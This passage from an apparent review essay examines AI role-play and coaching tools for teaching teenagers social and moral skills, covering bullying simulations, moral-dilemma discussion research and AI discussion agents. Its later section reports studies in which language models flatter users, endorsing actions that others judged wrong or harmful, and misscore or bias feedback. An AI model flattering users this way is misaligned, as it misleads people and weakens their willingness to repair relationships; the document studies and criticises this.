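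The characters were demanding. In one scene, Amy has posted a photo of a drunk friend for fun. She deletes it only if the participant explains that sharing it is a harmful breach of privacy and also accepts that Amy meant no harm. If the participant accuses her of deliberate bullying, she posts a second photo.

The researchers built three versions, each for a new group of people:

1. The bullying appeared among ordinary posts. All six participants scrolled past it in every scene, although they could recognise it when the researchers later asked them to slow down.
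2. The researchers removed the ordinary posts and highlighted the bullying in red. All eight participants noticed it, but only one commented in public.
3. A checklist suggested finding out the bully's motive and posting something publicly, without saying how. Twenty people used this version.

Everyone then faced new scenes of the same kinds without help. For three of the four kinds of bullying, more users of the third version spoke up publicly in these scenes than in their first attempts with the checklist. The increases were five people, three people and one person.

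According to Yang and colleagues, practice began to help only after people's attention shifted three times. They had to stop scrolling and take in what was happening. Then they had to stop thinking about themselves ("I'm not the type that speaks up") and think about the bully and the victim. Finally, they had to realise that a public comment also reaches everyone else watching. Some never made the third shift, and others went back to private messages when they no longer had the checklist. One participant agreed that commenting in public was the best approach but said, "It's just not something I do".

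The study is better evidence of what stops people from responding to bullying than of what helps them respond. It had no control group, the final scenes were also simulated, and the checklist made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see. The designers had also decided in advance which kind of message would work on each bully, so participants may have learned the rules of the simulation. The findings about obstacles are more believable because if people overlook bullying while a researcher watches them, they will probably overlook it at home too.

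Yang and colleagues also treat public comments as the goal, which is debatable. One participant commented publicly less often as the session went on, worrying that public criticism might itself feel like bullying, and wrote more thoughtful private messages instead. The researchers describe this person as an outlier, but the change could equally reflect better judgement.

The lesson for a tool like Dana's is that, in a set scenario, the learner doesn't have to notice the problem herself. She is told that Leo copied her work, that this matters and whom she should talk to. She can become very good at the conversation and still fail to see, some weeks later, that students in a group chat have turned on a classmate. To train noticing as well, a designer would have to include some problems without pointing them out.

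### From machines to people

How young people think of machines partly determines whether any of this carries over to real friends and teachers. Elbaum and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, *Can conversational agents change the way children talk to people?* It found that children quickly learn routines from a talking machine, but that they care about the difference between machines and people and consider the situation when deciding whether and how to use a routine with a person.

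This weakens a simple version of the displacement argument, in which a child who gets used to an obedient chatbot automatically expects obedience from friends. It is an equal problem for the practice argument, because good habits learned with the machine may not carry over to people either. Dana may stay calm with the simulated Leo because she thinks that is how one talks in the practice tool.

Research with robots gives some reason for optimism. Grewal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric social robotics in ASD*, reviewed work with autistic children and cite a study in which having a robot as a partner led children to start speaking to people 26% more often. Talking to a machine therefore did not replace talking to people in that study. But children who start speaking more often don't necessarily handle conversations well, and the reviewers recommend that future studies of conversational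 AI also measure understanding and give-and-take. Across studies, robots improved communication skills by about 0.35 on a scale very similar to d, a small to medium effect.

Noora offers the best evidence of transfer among these studies, but its final test closely resembled the training. In the test, someone mentioned a bad day or a good weekend, and the participant had to respond. A habit could plausibly carry over to a situation so similar to the exercise. Dana's talk with Ms Harris will be less like her practice session, because the real teacher may be in a hurry or may like Leo.

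Grewal and colleagues also warn that short studies can confuse novelty with learning, because children are often excited by a new robot and the excitement typically fades within weeks or months. They call for randomised trials at several sites with at least six months of follow-up. They add that evidence of safety and benefit in adults cannot replace studies of children. By that standard, even the results from the 968 adults who used Lend an Ear provide little evidence about 15-year-olds.

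### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned ordinary teenagers to practise with a simulated teacher, classmate or boss and then observed them in a difficult conversation with a real person. Such a trial would be feasible, and the earlier studies suggest how to design it.

The participants would be students aged 13 to 17 from several schools, most without a diagnosis. They would form the same three groups as in the trial missing from the adult experiments: advice alone, feedback on written answers, and feedback on practice with a character. Each group would spend half an hour a week on its activity for four weeks, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

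A week later, every student would take a new complaint, such as an unfair mark, to an adult trained to play a teacher. This adult would not know which group the student had been in. People who had not designed the tool would write the adult's instructions, so that the adult did not simply reward the phrases the tool teaches, as could have happened in the Rehearsal trial. Experienced teachers and other teenagers would then score recordings of these conversations. In a separate group task, one member would quietly be left out, and the researchers would record who noticed.

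The students would use their materials for five months and go without them in the sixth. Every week for all six months, they would report how many difficult conversations they had started and how many they had avoided. Classmates would name the students who handle disagreements well, as Vannini and colleagues had children name defenders. Software would record how often students in the third group went back to the character. If these students started fewer real conversations than the other groups, or stopped having them once the tool was gone, that would be the first strong support for the displacement argument from an experiment of this kind.

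The trial would have to be much larger than Noora's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 divided by d² people in each. With 15 people per group, Noora's trial could reliably detect only a d of about 1. If practice with a character had an effect of 0.35, as the robots did, each group would need about 130 students, or nearly 400 in all, plus extra to cover dropouts. Friends in different groups might also share what they had learned, which would hide some of the benefit. Assigning whole classes to each group would reduce that problem but require even more students.

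Job interviews might be the easiest to start with. A real interviewer is usually a stranger who asks prepared questions, so a staged interview with a manager is close to a real one. A staged quarrel with Leo would be much harder to make convincing, because the real Leo and Dana have to sit in the same history class the next day.

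## Studies of ethical reasoning

Dana could practise until her complaint is calm and specific and still treat Leo unfairly. If she never mentions that she sent him the file, Ms Harris may fail him for taking something he believed he could use. Before she works on her wording, Dana has to see this problem and decide what she owes him. A few AI tools try to train this kind of thinking, building on decades of research in which students discussed moral problems in class.

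### Four parts of a moral act

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components, which Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, call sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. In Dana's case they would be:

- **Sensitivity:** she notices that leaving out the file would mislead Ms Harris and could cost Leo the course.
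- **Judgement:** she decides that she ought to mention it, although it weakens her complaint.
- **Motivation:** she wants to be fair to Leo more than she wants to see him punished.
- **Character:** she goes through with it, even when Ms Harris frowns and asks why she didn't say so at once.

Any of these four components can fail while the others work. One participant in the imitation of Instagram, for example, agreed that a public comment was best but would not write one. If the components are separate, people's judgements should predict their actions only weakly, and Heinzelmann and colleagues report that they seem to. Improvement in one component is therefore little evidence of improvement in the other three.

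### What discussing dilemmas changed

Most of the older research measured judgement. Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, asked people about invented dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging ten times what her medicine cost him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and people were asked whether he should steal it. Kohlberg cared less about their answers than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. A student who would keep quiet about a classmate's cheating because the classmate's friends might take revenge is reasoning at an early stage. One who says that marks mean nothing unless everyone follows the same rules is at a later stage. The highest stages appeal to general moral principles.

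Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg took such discussions into classrooms in work published in 1975. According to the theory, students advance when they meet arguments one stage above their own, so teachers tried to supply these arguments or draw them out of the class. *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977) tested whether ordinary teachers could do this. Students' reasoning advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others, and was more likely to advance in classes that held more discussions.

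Later reviews found fairly consistent gains. *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education*, published by ASCD, a US association for educators, reports that students moved up a quarter to half a stage on average in about 80% of the semester-long studies.

*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of people from junior high school students to adults. All the studies used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that presents dilemmas and asks which considerations matter most. The later version described in *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* has five dilemmas with 12 considerations each, and measures how far people rely on personal interests, on existing laws and norms, or on moral ideals.

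Heinzelmann and colleagues report effect sizes from this meta-analysis of 0.36 to 0.41 for peer discussion of dilemmas and for programmes built on self-reflection, but only 0.09 for courses on academic subjects such as law and for programmes lasting three weeks or less. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best. People aged 24 and over gained more than those aged 13 to 23, perhaps partly because the older participants were more often volunteers. The larger effects are small to moderate, although Heinzelmann and colleagues equate them with four to five years of natural development.

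It is less clear what makes a discussion work. Berkowitz's *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* argued that the evidence for the "one stage above" rule was weaker than teaching manuals claimed. Berkowitz and two colleagues had pairs of undergraduates discuss dilemmas five times over about two months, with no teacher present. Students advanced most when their partner was only a third of a stage ahead, and less when their partner was further ahead or at their own level. This suggests that a useful partner shares most of the student's assumptions and adds something new. Dana may learn more from a friend who asks what Leo thought the file was for than from a lecture on justice.

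None of this showed that students behaved better. ASCD found that no study of dilemma discussion in its review had measured social or moral behaviour. One study it cites found that children at the second stage had more conduct problems than children at the first or third, so moving a child up a stage might be accompanied by worse conduct for a while.

Research from the 1920s also gives reason for doubt. Researchers gave nearly 11,000 young people, mostly in grades 5 to 8, opportunities to cheat. Students' honesty in one situation poorly predicted their honesty in another, and teachers' urging them to be honest did not necessarily affect what they did. Even if Dana is scrupulous in a simulated classroom, she may be less so in a real one.

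ASCD describes a more promising approach, in which students made decisions about their own school. At a small alternative school in Massachusetts, students and teachers discussed problems such as stealing and absenteeism, agreed on rules and enforced them together. Behaviour eventually improved in three of the four areas they tackled, but not in drug use, where students did not share their teachers' view that the school needed a rule. The school was unusual, and the students' decisions had consequences that decisions in a simulation lack.

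### Three students and three AI voices

Good discussions also need someone to lead them. Kohlberg later reported that a year after one successful project, no teacher was still holding the discussions. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) had an AI moderator lead discussions and added three AI participants, all played by GPT-4o. They tested the system with 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea (average age 22), in 15 groups of three.

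The AI participants were fictional students with different ethical outlooks. Yeon-Su Song, who studies social welfare, worries about people who are left out. Hoon Park, a philosophy student, stresses duties and worst cases. Mu-Young Lim, an engineer, asks what is practical. In early tests, simply telling the model to adopt a philosophical position produced vague answers, so the designers wrote out each character's background, style and values.

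The groups imagined that they were engineers designing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. Their discussion followed *Judgment Call*, a workshop game originally made for technology companies, and had four stages of 10 to 15 minutes:

1. List everyone the lens might affect, including people who never use it.
2. Write a review of the lens in a randomly assigned role, which specifies a person, a value such as privacy, and a stance.
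3. Use the reviews to identify the most serious problems.
4. Propose solutions.

In every stage except the second, participants first had 90 seconds to suggest ideas. They then took turns explaining their opinions and questioning one another, while the moderator set the speaking order, kept time and summarised.

Students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the session, using questionnaire statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose sharply, with effect sizes of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences.

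These figures are far higher than the 0.36 to 0.41 from the older research, but they measure something different. Students were asked about their awareness of harms just after spending an hour listing the people a product might harm, so they were likely to say they were aware of them. In Lend an Ear, self-ratings were also a poor guide to performance. A stronger test of sensitivity would be to give students an unfamiliar product without mentioning ethics and count the problems they raised. The test would also take place some weeks later, since the older programmes that lasted three weeks or less achieved very little.

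The study had no comparison group either. Seo and colleagues explain that a fair one is hard to design, because three students without AI would form a smaller group, while replacing the AI participants with three more people would change several things at once. This makes it difficult for researchers to isolate the effect of the AI voices. Teachers have a simpler choice between running the game with the software or with a sheet of instructions, and a trial could compare those two directly.

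The study is more informative about how the AI participants changed the conversation. Several students valued hearing concerns that a room of engineers would not have raised. One suspected that real social welfare students would have felt discouraged in such a group, while the AI character Yeon-Su kept speaking up for marginalised people. Another student began judging solutions by whether Yeon-Su would be satisfied with them. The AI participants also kept to the topic, so nobody had to bring the group back to it.

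But students talked less to one another. They addressed 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to AI participants, when an even spread would have been 60%. Questioning a person felt riskier because it could seem confrontational. One student admitted to asking an AI about an opinion that a fellow student shared, and getting only about 80% of the desired answer. Talking less to peers is a drawback if discussion with them is what helps. *A narrative review of undergraduate peer-based healthcare ethics teaching* describes two studies, of dietetics and nursing students, in which more peer discussion was associated with larger gains on the Defining Issues Test. Students who enjoy ethics may talk about it more, but neither study gives any reason to replace their conversations. Dana might also find it easier to ask a simulated Leo why he used her section, but only the real Leo knows the reason.

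Students treated the AI better when other people were present. They said they read its opinions more carefully than they would have alone, and one thought that, without an audience, they would have kept ordering it to try another perspective. Someone practising alone can do that whenever a character says something unwelcome.

### Ninth-graders and a classroom AI

*Ethics Training Agents* tested young adults. Burriss, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed the online game in *Agents of ViTAL* for middle school and tried it with 80 ninth-graders, who are usually 14 or 15 in the United States. Players advise a fictional school on whether to adopt PresenterPal, an AI system that gives feedback in the classroom.

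They first question simulated teachers, students, administrators and IT staff, and collect evidence such as newspaper cuttings about data leaks. Some choices involve trade-offs, such as whether to keep student data on the school's own computers or on cloud servers, given a limited budget and the risk of an attack. Each group then ranks the risks and benefits, covering privacy, bias and environmental impact, and agrees on a recommendation.

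A chatbot called EthicsBot joins the discussion and asks students to consider another point of view or explain their reasoning, without supplying answers. That should make it harder for students to leave the decision to the chatbot, but the version Burriss and colleagues describe follows a script. They are still developing one that uses a language model, with high school students advising on how it should behave and how to prevent overreliance and invented facts. Unlike the scripted bot, a language model will have an answer to give, and students who want to finish early will ask for it.

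Burriss and colleagues report strong engagement and say that students reasoned well, often drawing on their own experience of AI. They give no measure of learning, no before-and-after scores and no comparison group. The pilot shows that four classes could use the game and were interested in it. However, the game is closer in format to the older discussion programmes than Dana's practice tool is, because students have to persuade one another.

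### A coach that gives bad advice

A practice tool with a coach raises a different problem because the coach can steer what the learner says. Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, tested the effect of steering people in opposite directions. The study focused on ableism, particularly small slights that treat disabled people as helpless, childlike or abnormal.

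The analysis covered 160 US adults, most of them under 45, in four groups of 40. Three groups chatted with a disabled character, played by GPT-4o, at a party or in an office. They differed in what appeared beside the chat before each reply:

- A *biased coach* suggested subtly ableist remarks, such as asking Alex whether his disability made it harder to enjoy the party.
- An *inclusive coach* suggested ordinary ones, such as asking whether he was enjoying the party.
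- The third group had no coach.

The fourth group read a training text about such slights, with quizzes, and had no conversation.

Five days before this session, everyone had read 20 short scenes, half containing a slight. After the session, they read 20 new ones. For each scene, they rated on a seven-point scale how the disabled person would feel, and whether that person would regard it as a standard social experience. The table shows how the ratings of feelings changed. A negative number means people judged the scenes more hurtful than before.

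| Group | Scenes with a slight | Neutral scenes | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coach | −0.74 | −0.07 | +0.67 |
| Inclusive coach | −0.28 | +0.20 | +0.48 |
| No coach | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.39 |
| Reading | −0.58 | −0.20 | +0.38 |

The people who received the worst advice became the best at telling slights from neutral remarks. On the other question, the gap similarly grew by 0.85 points after biased coaching but by only 0.03 after reading. Taheri and colleagues think people learned by rejecting suggestions, which required them to work out what was wrong with each one and find something better to say.

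A simpler possible explanation is that people with the biased coach improved just by seeing examples, since it showed them one ableist remark after another while the inclusive coach showed none. The biased coach's suggestions probably also revealed the study's purpose, which the researchers had kept from participants. Separating these explanations would require another group that saw the same remarks, labelled as bad examples, without having to resist them.

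Taheri and colleagues also conclude that dialogue worked better than reading, which is only partly right. Readers became more alert to hurtful scenes than people who chatted with the inclusive coach or without a coach, but they also grew more suspicious of harmless scenes. On feelings, Taheri and colleagues report that the group without a coach improved reliably more than the readers at telling the two kinds of scene apart. But the average gains were 0.39 and 0.38, so that result looks like a mistake. The sample had also shrunk considerably from 302 people at the first test, because of dropouts and exclusions for incomplete or invalid data.

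Of the 80 participants with a coach, 34 rejected or ignored suggestions, mostly in the biased group. One called the topics "rude and offensive". Others said that resisting took effort and made it hard to reply naturally. Participants welcomed the inclusive coach more, especially for getting a conversation started, but more than half of its group still found it directive. One participant remarked that "that ship had sailed" when the coach suggested going back to the character's memories, because the participant had already moved on to films.

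Dana's coach should not slip in bad advice without telling her, because a 15-year-old may not spot it. Taheri and colleagues recommend deliberately biased examples only in a clearly labelled training mode, with the user's consent. The coach could show Dana three possible openings, tell her that one is misleading, and ask her to find it and explain why. The misleading one could be the opening that leaves out the file.

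### When advice sounds reasonable

This experiment measured whether people recognise slights, and the coach suggested what to say without telling anyone what was right. It still hints at whether users adopt a chatbot's moral views. Taheri and colleagues cite research in which people often considered advice from an algorithm more reliable than the same advice from a person, and debate-style studies in which models such as ChatGPT changed opinions more effectively than human opponents did. Their own participants, however, seem to have been much harder to influence.

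The difference may lie in how bad the advice looked. Most adults can see that it is rude to ask a stranger at a party about his disability. People followed the coach more often when its suggestions were inclusive and fitted the conversation. So advice that sounds decent is the most likely to change Dana's mind. She will probably refuse if the coach tells her to humiliate Leo, but she may well agree if it says that the file isn't relevant because he should have asked first, particularly since chatbots tend to flatter users into feeling they are in the right.

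Berkowitz cites a 1979 study in which people preferred lower-stage moral arguments to more advanced ones when the lower-stage arguments were worded more elaborately. Language models produce elaborate wording easily, so a weak argument from an AI coach may persuade Dana because of how it is worded. Seo and colleagues also worried that students would mistake fluent reasoning for expertise, and they made their AI participants undergraduates partly to encourage students to challenge them.

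An experiment on moral advice has to examine why people change their minds as well as how many do. If the coach points out that Leo could fail the course, and Dana then decides to mention the file, the coach has done what a good teacher would do. Researchers could ask adolescents for a judgement, randomly give them advice for or against it, and ask for their judgement and reasons a week later. It would be a bad sign if advice in either direction moved them equally far and they could only repeat what the chatbot had said, and a better sign if they could explain the new consideration and apply it to a case the chatbot had never mentioned.

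### One outlook under several names

Critics can object that a discussion with several AI characters offers less variety than it appears to. In *Ethics Training Agents*, the same model played the care-minded student, the dutiful one and the practical one. If all three characters share the model's outlook, students may mistake their agreement for a wide consensus among thoughtful people.

The students' experience partly supports this. They said that the AI participants accepted nearly every point, whatever their supposed philosophy, and rated them below their human peers for contributing distinct perspectives. Students' ratings of the three AI participants did not differ reliably from one another. The AI participants' ideas were often new but so easy to accept that students thought "oh, okay" and moved on. Despite their different assigned philosophies, the AI participants all tended to object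 only when someone denied a value outright, for example by claiming that engineers needn't care about ethics.

Real teenagers take a wider range of moral positions. In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg reports a junior high school teacher's account of classes that kept arguing that cheating was all right, however often the subject came up. The teacher believed that students should reach their own conclusions but was unhappy with this one. None of the three AI students seems likely to argue for cheating with conviction. Yet Dana will meet people who believe it is all right, possibly including Leo, and she needs to be able to answer them.

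Someone also has to choose which outlooks to include. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their characters reflected their own design choices and could not represent every position. The views missing from human groups differ from one classroom to the next, but if a thousand schools use the same three characters, all their students will miss the same views. Kohlberg's scale of moral development also takes a side by putting abstract principles at the top, for instance against someone who thinks that loyalty to a friend should come first. Kohlberg thought he had avoided this problem by showing that people in every culture develop through the same stages.

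Defenders can reply that a position can be useful without being sincere. Debaters learn by answering arguments their opponents were told to make. If the simulated Leo insists that sending a file "for ideas" gives permission to use it, Dana has to explain why it doesn't. This seems right, but only if the character defends its position. The students in *Ethics Training Agents* complained that theirs rarely did. They also wanted to know how the characters had reached their opinions, because a bare conclusion gave them little to argue with.

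One remedy is to have an AI participant hold a specific objection until the student answers it, much as the simulated smokers had to be persuaded in stages. Another is to assign the position to the learner, as the second stage of *Judgment Call* does. Dana could play Leo for ten minutes and defend him to a sceptical Ms Harris. The model would not need three philosophies for that, and Dana would have to find the best reasons for Leo's side herself, including the one about the file.

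## Experiments on AI feedback: flattery, wrong scores and false confidence

Dana relies on the coach to tell her which of her attempts were good, and this can hurt her learning in three ways. The coach can praise a poor move, for example by calling her complaint fair when she has left out that she sent Leo the file. It can penalise a good move, such as admitting that she sent it, because the admission weakens her case. Even if the coach's advice is sound, she may rely on it so much that she never learns to judge her own wording.

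### Five attempts and two sets of scores

Suppose Dana practises her complaint five times. The coach scores each attempt out of ten, and three teachers who know the school later score the same conversations without seeing the coach's marks. The numbers are invented.

| Attempt | What Dana does | AI coach | Teachers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls Leo a cheat | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Describes the shared document | 7 | 6 |
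| 3 | Also admits that she sent Leo the file | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | Leaves out the file and thanks Ms Harris warmly | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | Says the same in smoother words | 9 | 5 |

On average, the coach scores Dana 1.2 points too high (6.6 compared with 5.4). But it scores the third attempt too low, which partly cancels out its overly high scores on the others. If we ignore the direction of each error, the coach is wrong by 2.4 points on average.

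Dana would conclude that she has improved from 4 to 9, that mentioning the file was a mistake, and that she is ready for the real Ms Harris. According to the teachers, she did best on the third attempt and then got worse. Subtracting 1.2 from every score would not help, because the fifth attempt would still look best. A coach that gave every attempt exactly two points too many would do less damage, because Dana might go to Ms Harris too soon but would use her best version.

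### How often models take the user's side

The best-known evidence of flattery comes from advice rather than role-play. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for personal advice
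- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from cases in which the community had decided that they did
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature

Another model then checked whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among replies that took a clear side.

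On the general requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models endorsed 51% of the forum users whom the community had faulted and 47% of the harmful actions. Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results and a ratio is impossible for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

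These rates leave out the many replies that took no clear side. On the general requests, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of 3,027 cases. The rates therefore show which way models lean when they give one, but are a weaker guide to how often they flatter.

### One flattering conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults, whose average age was 38. They preregistered the experiments, which means they published their plan before collecting data. In two of the experiments, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a critical model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models do.

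Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
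| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat is the most realistic test, and it produced the smallest effects. The effect sizes (d), estimated from the published margins of error, were about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.3 for willingness to repair. Flattery also affected the messages people wrote to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

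Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness to use the model again, which is much weaker than emotional dependence.

Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser objective. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced two of the live chats, both about leaving a sibling out. The sycophantic model approved of the decision and praised the user's communication, while the critical one called the exclusion unjustified and asked the user to consider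 the sibling's side.

The experiments had no group that talked to a neutral model or to no model at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without such a group, it is unclear how much flattery made people more stubborn and how much criticism made them more contrite. Cheng worries that people will "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations" (Stanford University, 2026), but the experiments measured opinions and intentions after a single exchange, not skills.

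### Objections and a different result

In a letter published in Science in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the main findings but questioned the comparison with people. Meng argued that online commenters may not represent real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY*). Dana's best friend, for example, might well take her side against Leo.

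In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that they chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider. Paid online raters gave similar results. They left open whether friends would agree more or less than strangers. Their defence is fair when the AI is a coach, because Dana needs an outsider's judgement from it and can get loyalty from her friend.

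Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) posed a larger challenge in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which included a group that did not chat with AI. Their 1,500 participants each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, chatted with an ordinary model, or chatted with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

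The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides and used this model ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the two sides to move further apart. The more sycophantic model weakened this convergence but did not reverse it, and participants found that model less useful and less enjoyable.

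The most likely explanation is that even a flattering model supplied facts and some opposing arguments, and that users took the flattery into account. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did.

Both papers found that more flattery leaves people closer to their initial views. They differ on whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested. But their tasks were very different from a quarrel with a friend. A model can add facts about an investment, whereas all its information about Leo comes from Dana, who has reasons to leave things out. Their result is a good reason to doubt that AI advice always entrenches people's views, but a weaker reason to trust it in a personal dispute.

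### Do newer models flatter less?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also covers 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and the researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) shows how older tests of sycophancy can give false reassurance. It applied such tests, including whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, to GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sycophancy was 0% in 22 of 24 comparisons. But on a social test with personal questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user in 80% of its replies, compared with 30% for people. That test had only ten questions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

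*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Gemini models, found low sycophancy on average across 8,830 scored replies. More sycophantic replies tended to score worse for accuracy, although the same AI judge gave both scores at once. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a difference in sycophancy between models' public apps and the programming interfaces that developers use. Results for a model in one setting may not apply in another, so a company that builds a practice tool has to test the finished tool.

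### From advice to coaching

An adviser usually hears one side of a quarrel, while a practice coach can read everything that both characters said. The coach also judges only how Dana put her case, not whether she was right. These differences should make flattery easier to avoid, and some coaches are instead too critical, as CARE's was with one learner. A school therefore cannot use Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rates to estimate how often a coach will overpraise.

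Students would probably also find it hard to notice flattery from an AI coach. If they prefer flattering feedback, a school cannot use their ratings of the coach to judge whether it is accurate. A mark out of ten also looks objective, and people who saw their adviser as objective were the most strongly affected.

The effect on apologies is most likely to carry over when Dana rehearses a quarrel she is really having. Praise for how she argued can then sound like agreement that Leo was wrong. In an invented scene, she has no relationship to repair. No study appears to have compared flattering and accurate coaches in role-play and then observed how learners treated the other person.

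### Does AI score social skill as people do?

For some behaviours, AI scores agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts, a group of paid online workers and three AI models rated 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how much unrequested advice the supporter gave.

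The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paid workers were less reliable.

Agreement between experts was high for behaviour that is visible in the text. It was typically 0.69 for two experts judging whether the supporter gave unrequested advice and whether they encouraged the other person to say more. It was only 0.43 on whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding, and 0.29 on a similar question from another rating scheme. When experts disagree that much, there is no settled answer for an AI coach to match. Dana therefore has more reason to accept a comment that she asked no questions than one that she showed no understanding.

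In the CARE trial, Louie and colleagues trained software to recognise messages whose empathy needed improvement. The software agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, but that figure overstates its ability. Such messages were uncommon, so software that never flagged one would also have been right most of the time. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.39. The software was much better at recognising strong empathy (0.74), and the researchers used only that measure of empathy in their results.

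Two other studies support this. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) found that AI and human raters agreed about as well on collaboration as two human raters did. Hasan and colleagues found weaker agreement on whether clinicians had been explicit. This was also the only skill on which SOPHIE's users showed no significant improvement, so the software may have missed a real one.

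Comments on individual messages are harder to get right than overall scores. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, physicians in Germany had two 20-minute text chats with simulated patients while an AI commented on their technique. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, 85% of these comments were wholly or partly correct, and 84% of participants considered the feedback accurate. The other 15% of comments were entirely wrong, and partly correct comments can also mislead.

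### Whose manners count as good?

An AI model that agrees closely with human raters may also share their biases. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) found that native speakers rated non-native writing lower for competence and warmth, and that six AI models did the same to a lesser degree. Neither the speakers nor the models were told who the writers were. An AI coach with this bias might tell a teenager who recently moved to a new country that her apology sounds cold, when only her grammar is unusual.

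*Invisible Filters* (2025) compared AI scores for job interviews from India and the UK, with names and places removed. The Indian interviews scored lower on all four qualities measured. The researchers suspect that the AI scoring favours Western ways of speaking, although the interviews may also have differed in substance.

Politeness varies between cultures. *Taarof* is a Persian custom in which, for example, a guest declines an offer several times before accepting it. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tested five models on 450 scenarios. Each model got at most 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof right, compared with 76–93% of those that called for directness. An AI coach that made the same mistakes could mark a polite refusal as evasive.

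Models can also be too indirect. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites research in which models hedged and used indirect wording even where people preferred to build rapport. The girl who tried out the word "empathetic" in Lilo had noticed a similar mismatch with how children talk. In *SPLIT* (2026), AI judges agreed only weakly with people about empathy and missed things that required knowledge of Ukrainian culture.

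Autistic teenagers face a related risk. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that preference training penalises ways of speaking that differ from the majority's. Noora's rejection of "Sorry to hear that. Me too." may be a small example. *NeuroWise* (2026) describes the "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, while autistic people often understand one another more easily. On this view, a coach that corrects only the autistic speaker treats a shared misunderstanding as that speaker's fault.

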